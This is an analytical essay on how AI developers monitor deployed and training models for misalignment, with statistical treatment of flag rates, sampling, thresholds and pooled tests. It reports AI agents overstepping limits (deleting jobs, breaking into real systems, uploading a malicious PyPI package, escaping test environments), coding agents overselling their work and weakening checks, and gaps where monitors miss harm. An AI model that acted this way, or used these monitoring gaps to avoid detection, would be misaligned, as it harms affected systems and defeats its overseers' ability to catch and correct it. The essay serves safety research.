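Suppose the probes flag every B, C and D in the running example. They flag 11,160 transcripts, including 160 harmful ones, and miss the 40 harmful transcripts that got an A. A random 5% of the As is about 49,400 transcripts, which would contain two of those 40 on average. Each sampled transcript represents 20, so if the team found two harmful ones, it would estimate that the probes missed 40. The probes would then have caught 160 out of 200, a true-positive rate of 80%.

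This estimate is rough because it depends on only two harmful transcripts. The number missed could plausibly be anything from about 6 to 140, and the true-positive rate from 53% to 96%. In about 13% of batches, the sample would contain no harmful transcripts, and the team could then be 95% confident that the probes had missed fewer than about 60. After ten batches, the sample would contain about 20 harmful transcripts, which would narrow the range for the true-positive rate to roughly 72% to 87%.

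In this example, the sample also makes up more than four fifths of the reviewer's work, but it contains only two of the 162 harmful transcripts that the reviewer reads.

The reviewer may also make mistakes. If it recognises only half of the harmful transcripts in each group, the team will find 80 among the flagged transcripts and estimate 20 among the rest. The estimated total will be half the true number, but the estimate of the probes' true-positive rate will still be 80%. The reviewer's false positives would distort the results more than its misses, as in any estimate of rare harm, so people would have to check each case it confirms.

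Random sampling makes sense because the probes might give an unknown form of misalignment the same scores as ordinary traffic, though a sample that favoured high scores, like Pinterest's, would usually find more missed cases for the same effort. The random sample can't reveal a form of misalignment that the reviewer also misses. It also doesn't measure what the reviewer misses in the reinforcement learning runs and Codex traffic that skip the probes.

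### Comparing flag rates

OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across training steps, and in December 2026 it said it uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. The number of flags at a given step is a threshold count. If 10,000 transcripts from an early step contain 20 flags and 10,000 from a later step contain 40, the difference of 20 flags is 20/√60, or about 2.6, standard deviations.

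A rise like this could mean that the model is behaving worse, or that it now writes longer transcripts or uses a new tool that the monitor scores as suspicious. The model changes throughout training, so its benign transcripts change too. A rise in flags is therefore a reason to read some of the flagged transcripts.

Comparing two finished models in real use is harder still, because they may have different users and tasks. One of OpenAI's solutions is Deployment Simulation, in which different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the original files and a record of the original tool calls.

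Testing both models on the same conversations removes much of the random variation from the comparison. Suppose an old model and a new one each continue the same 100,000 conversations. The monitor flags both models in 300 of them, only the old model in 60 and only the new one in 90. If the analyst treated the totals of 360 and 390 as independent samples, the difference would be 30/√750, or about 1.1 standard deviations. But the 300 shared flags cancel out, so the difference is 30/√150, or about 2.4 standard deviations.

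This comparison controls for differences in traffic, but the simulated conversations may not be realistic enough. OpenAI warns that inconsistent simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial, which can change its behaviour. The company also found that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring followed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Test results may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but the rate of misbehaviour in a test isn't a reliable base rate for real traffic.

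### Anthropic's flags and weekly reading

Anthropic checks much of its staff's use of its models after the fact. In April 2026, it published flag rates for two monitors. One reads only a model's output, including its reasoning, and flagged 1.2% of the traffic it checked. The other also reads the prompt and flagged 0.3% at first, then 1% after Anthropic switched to a version that reasons before giving its verdict.

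A second stage removes 95% of the second monitor's flags. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week, chosen from both monitors' flags with the help of automatic summaries.

The number of trajectories researchers read is a poor measure of harm, because it depends on their time and would be about 50 even in a week with no harm. The number of flags is more informative. At a 1% flag rate, a million benign items would produce an average of 10,000 flags with a standard deviation of about 100, so 300 extra flags would be three standard deviations above the average. After the second stage, an average of 500 flags would remain with a standard deviation of about 22, so 67 extra flags would be enough.

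Counting after the second stage works only if that stage keeps most of the real cases. Anthropic tested this by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With only five transcripts, this result is consistent with a true-positive rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many computing jobs, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk behaviour. The company also regularly changes this stage's filters without measuring how many real cases the new ones miss.

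### Traffic that no monitor reads

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on this monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, lists the share of internal traffic that the monitors check:

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
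| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Long transcripts are more likely to be checked than these percentages suggest, because each exchange is another chance for the monitor to sample the transcript. At a 0.2% rate, the monitor has an 86% chance of reading at least one exchange in a transcript of 1,000. But it also has to read an exchange that reveals the harm. If only ten exchanges do, the chance of reading at least one of them is about 2%.

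Anthropic compares most of these gaps to a lower true-positive rate. This comparison is reasonable as long as harmful behaviour is no more common in the unchecked traffic than in the rest. By the rule of three, finding no harm in traffic sampled at 0.2% is compatible with about 1,500 harmful exchanges, even if the monitor never makes a mistake. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic sampled at this rate.

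Some traffic had no monitoring. In one case, Anthropic didn't log an employee's AI use. That employee's agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its biological weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The setting that kept the classifiers off also stopped the system from recording flags, so there were no scores to pool.

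Anthropic later ran a different classifier over the transcripts it had kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts that weren't part of deliberate testing, and reviewers found no concerning misuse in them. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm the new classifier would miss.

### Relying on repeated attempts

Anthropic's April report also argues that monitoring would probably catch a model that repeatedly tried to cause serious harm, because the model would have to escape detection every time. If the monitor has an 80% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, it has a 20% chance of missing a single attempt but only a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row.

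But a model might try only once. Anthropic considers a model with n good opportunities that acts on each with the same probability, and chooses that probability to make exactly one attempt as likely as possible. The best choice is 1/n, and the probability of exactly one attempt is then

(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

For large n, the model makes exactly one attempt about 37% of the time. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model is more likely to make either no attempts or at least two, which happens about 63% of the time.

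However, the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never attempts anything. In this worst case, a model that makes any attempt has a 58% chance of making exactly one, which gives the monitor a single chance to catch it. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to choose its rate so precisely. If the model made three attempts on average, only 16% of the cases with any attempt would have just one. The argument is therefore reasonable for models that misbehave fairly often, but much weaker for very rare misbehaviour.

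Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

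### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office gave the exact number as 141,006 and asked whether Anthropic could confirm there were no other incidents.

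The first scan missed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent had searched for the transcripts to scan and missed a set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Lowering the threshold or improving the weights could not have revealed the incident, because the first scan did not include its transcript.

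Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage passed on about 1.9% of the transcripts, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of at most about 52, even if it caught every incident. The four incidents involved seven separate runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. If all seven passed the first stage, they made up about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed. To leave people only 100 benign transcripts to read, Claude would have had to reject all but about 1 in 92,000 of the benign transcripts it reviewed.

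Harm was too rare here for a pooled test to be useful, so the team had to find the individual transcripts. Seven harmful runs among 9.2 million flags give a signal of 7/√9,200,000, or about 0.002 standard deviations. Even a monitor that checked all 481 million transcripts, caught all seven runs and flagged only one benign transcript in a million would flag about 481 benign transcripts, for a signal of 7/√481, or about 0.3. To reach 3, it could flag no more than about five benign transcripts in the whole search, and someone could then read all 12 flagged transcripts.

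The search identified all four known incidents. If these were a random sample of incidents, the team could be 95% confident that the search catches at least 47% of all incidents. If there were four more that nobody had found, a search that catches 47% would have about an 8% chance of missing all four. A search that catches 90% would miss a single further incident 10% of the time.

But the four incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, so they weren't a random sample. The search is therefore strong evidence that those transcripts contained few other incidents of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about harm that leaves no sign of internet access or that Claude would fail to recognise.

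Monitors may realistically fail to recognize a harmful event. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A mixture statistic based on these monitors' scores could have counted the PyPI transcript as slight evidence against harm.

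### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions

Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to measure in a few thousand transcripts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, which makes tools for analysing how AI agents behave. The sessions came from the public data set SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. Language model judges looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens checks on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

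| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These are the shares of sessions that a judge flagged as severe. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary sessions, more than half of the flags in SWE-chat would be false. Zhang designed the rubrics to avoid false positives in severe cases. In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the rate of flags for monitor evasion rounds to 0.0%, which means at most one flag, so the judge's false-positive rate for monitor evasion is probably below 0.13% on those sessions. At 0.13%, only about six of the roughly 95 flags in SWE-chat would be false, but the judge may make more mistakes on SWE-chat, where the users and projects are different.

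The difference between the two sources is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show which models behave better. Zhang warns against comparing models because each worked on a different set of sessions, and the sets weren't chosen at random.

Severe misbehaviour can be much more common than this in tests that invite it. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. When Anthropic recreated the situation behind the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At these rates, a team can read every transcript and doesn't need a pooled test.

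The choice of batch therefore matters a great deal. If nearly all the harm comes from one kind of test, adding millions of unrelated transcripts mostly adds false positives. Removing 99% of the benign transcripts without losing any harmful ones would make a count's signal ten times as large.

### Why developers might prefer thresholds

Neither OpenAI's December post nor the monitoring section of Anthropic's April report describes weighting scores by their likelihood ratios and adding them up across transcripts. The companies may still do this, since OpenAI's post is an overview and Anthropic leaves some details of its monitoring out of the public version of its report.

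The closest public example of pooling is Anthropic's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect cyberattacks and weapons projects whose individual requests look harmless. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has already caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. But reading related requests together can reveal attacks that adding up their scores would miss. A request for a list of employees and a request for a convincing email may each deserve a low score, and the sum would still be low, but a monitor that reads both could recognise a phishing attack.

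One reason to use thresholds is that people have limited time to read trajectories. A team that can read 50 a week needs the 50 most worrying ones, and a likelihood ratio for the whole batch doesn't identify them.

Severity matters as well as probability. A transcript with a 5% chance of showing an agent stealing passwords may deserve attention before one with a 90% chance of showing an exaggerated progress report. A likelihood ratio measures only how strongly a score suggests harm, so a team that wants to account for severity would need separate tests for different kinds of harm, or an extra set of weights. With thresholds, the team can send transcripts in the severe categories to human reviewers first. Reviewers can then miss other incidents, and Anthropic's focus on high-risk behaviour is probably why the two job deletions never reached its researchers.

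Monitors also change often. When Anthropic's second monitor went from flagging 0.3% of traffic to flagging 1%, the expected number of flags in a million items rose from 3,000 to 10,000. A pooled test that still used the old rate would have reported an excess of about 128 standard deviations. The two rates come from different periods, so a change in traffic may explain part of the increase, but a team couldn't tell how much without running the new monitor on old traffic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that after its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added new classifiers and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Each such change requires a new estimate of the benign distribution. A test based on likelihood ratios also needs a new estimate of the harmful distribution, for which there are far fewer examples. A team that only wants a list of items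 to read needs neither estimate, because it can move the threshold until the list is the right length.

A single event can require immediate action. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the barriers around them. In a replay of an earlier incident in which agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. A test that needed a month of scores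 would have been far too late and wouldn't have identified which agents to stop.
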